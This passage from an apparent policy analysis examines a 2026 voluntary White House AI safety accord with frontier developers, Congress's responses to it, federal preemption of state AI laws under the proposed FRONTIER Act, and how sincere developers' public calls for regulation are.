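When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said their leaders were "outstanding people". According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, his adviser David Sacks argued that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

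Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and Amodei said that people were still discussing how to address the risks. Neither described it as a substitute for law. Representative Ro Khanna, a critic of the accord, welcomed its independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. This would remove the accord's most obvious weakness, that the audited company hires the auditor and receives the report. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

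#### Whether it stopped a law

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they threatened national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, objected.

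Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill handed too much power to the board and the department, wanted a role for independent judges, and said any federal standard must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He did not mention the accord, which the White House had yet to publish. He was also working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with two other senators, one of them a Democrat.

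Speaker Mike Johnson comes closer to treating the accord as a ceiling. After the White House meeting, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews without saying what he wanted in a law. That response is useful to companies that want to avoid regulation.

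But Johnson had already been calling for voluntary commitments, and Trump had opposed regulation for just as long. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who remained opposed. The companies' promises didn't lead either man to give up on a law. The accord gave them something to offer a worried public, which may have made their position easier to maintain, though nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

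Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, drew the opposite lesson. He saw the meeting as the start of a process in which Congress would ask the industry what rules it could work under and perhaps require some form of certification. The accord's sentence about later legislation leaves room for this. Its wording therefore suited both supporters who expected it to be a minimum that law would build on and those who wanted it to be the most that companies would have to do.

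#### What has followed

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the officials were meant to avoid overregulation. The group has also considered how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several of the companies. He has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

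At their meeting on 3 December, the signatories accepted the dates for an auditor and for minimum standards, and agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will monitor their models' alignment in critical areas. Their commitment on board committees is weaker. In the White House's wording, quoted by CNA, the companies "will aim" to convene them by 31 January 2027, about when the task force's report should come out. These dates make the accord more than symbolic, but the companies still write the minimum standards they have promised to meet.

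Lawmakers can turn a voluntary standard into a legal minimum only if they can read it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the White House in September to release its framework for reviewing frontier models so that members of Congress could use it in writing their own rules. If a government and a few companies keep the details of a voluntary scheme private, legislators can still cite the scheme as a reason to delay legislation, but they cannot copy its requirements into law.

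### A federal law as the ceiling

The greatest danger to stricter rules may be a weak federal statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one that, according to the privacy group EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's law did not address frontier safety, but its replacement shows that governments can weaken legal requirements under pressure unrelated to voluntary frameworks.

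The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mostly with those subjects, so the federal rules would have limited what any state could add.

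In November Trahan released an outline that would reverse this clause. Under what she calls "floor preemption", states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and only weaker state laws would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely to advance there, though not in the Senate or at the White House. The full text is not yet public, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

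The technology industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent requirements cost small firms the most and could drive some services out of certain states. This concern is reasonable for age verification laws, where he has pointed to real conflicts, but weaker for frontier safety, because very few companies train models above the bill's threshold and the two main state laws are already much alike. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has the better argument on timing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objected to a three-year limit on state rules in the proposed federal law because "three years is a lifetime in AI". This year he withdrew his own bill, which would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to bring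 it back.

In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards. It had started with disclosure and went on to require outside checks, as people who expected disclosure rules to be a floor had predicted. Those rules could still become a ceiling if Congress adopts the original version of the FRONTIER Act's clause.

### What the calls for regulation cost

Several developers asked for law in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if low bars were mainly a way to avoid it. Besides publishing his essay on pacing, Amodei proposed legislation to limit how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI called on 9 September for mandatory national safety rules, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both supported Amodei's appeal. The critics have to explain these calls, and the easiest explanation is that developers lose little by making them.

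A company risks little by asking for a law that the president will probably veto. Trump had made clear that he would not limit AI development, and at the end of September he promised never to "stifle" it. National rules could also save a developer money if they replaced stricter state ones, and a limit on everybody's pace would protect whichever developer was ahead when it began.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Senator Josh Hawley's accusation that executives who warn of catastrophe also back measures that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and give them a part in writing their own rules. He would make companies liable for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly, which doesn't require anybody to agree on a safety bar. His suspicion is fair, but a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also need an exemption, because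 competitors that agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law.

Other steps did cost money. OpenAI's training pauses also took time, but the company chose them itself, so they do not show that it would accept a law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. That is a small sum for the company, but it went toward a political fight over actual legislation. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had helped to fund a rival group called Leading the Future, which in late 2025 announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Brockman gave in his own name, and OpenAI supported the final act, but a legislator who hears OpenAI ask for regulation may reasonably consider its president's donations.

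Anthropic also risked more than most companies by annoying the administration with a call for limits that the president had rejected. It had been in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the Cato analysis cites the use of export controls against its models as an example of how the government can in effect ban a product. Anthropic then signed the president's accord, whose terms fell far short of what Amodei had called for.

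The best test of a developer's sincerity would be whether it publicly supports a specific bill that requires more than it already does, while the bill can still pass. Endorsing SB 53 was a weak test for Anthropic, which already complied with most of it, and supporting SB 1047 was a somewhat stronger one. Supporting Warner's bill would be an even stronger test, because the bill would make a voluntary review compulsory and let officials see a model 45 days before its release. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of raising their share price. A developer could answer him by supporting the bill or publishing the wording it would accept.
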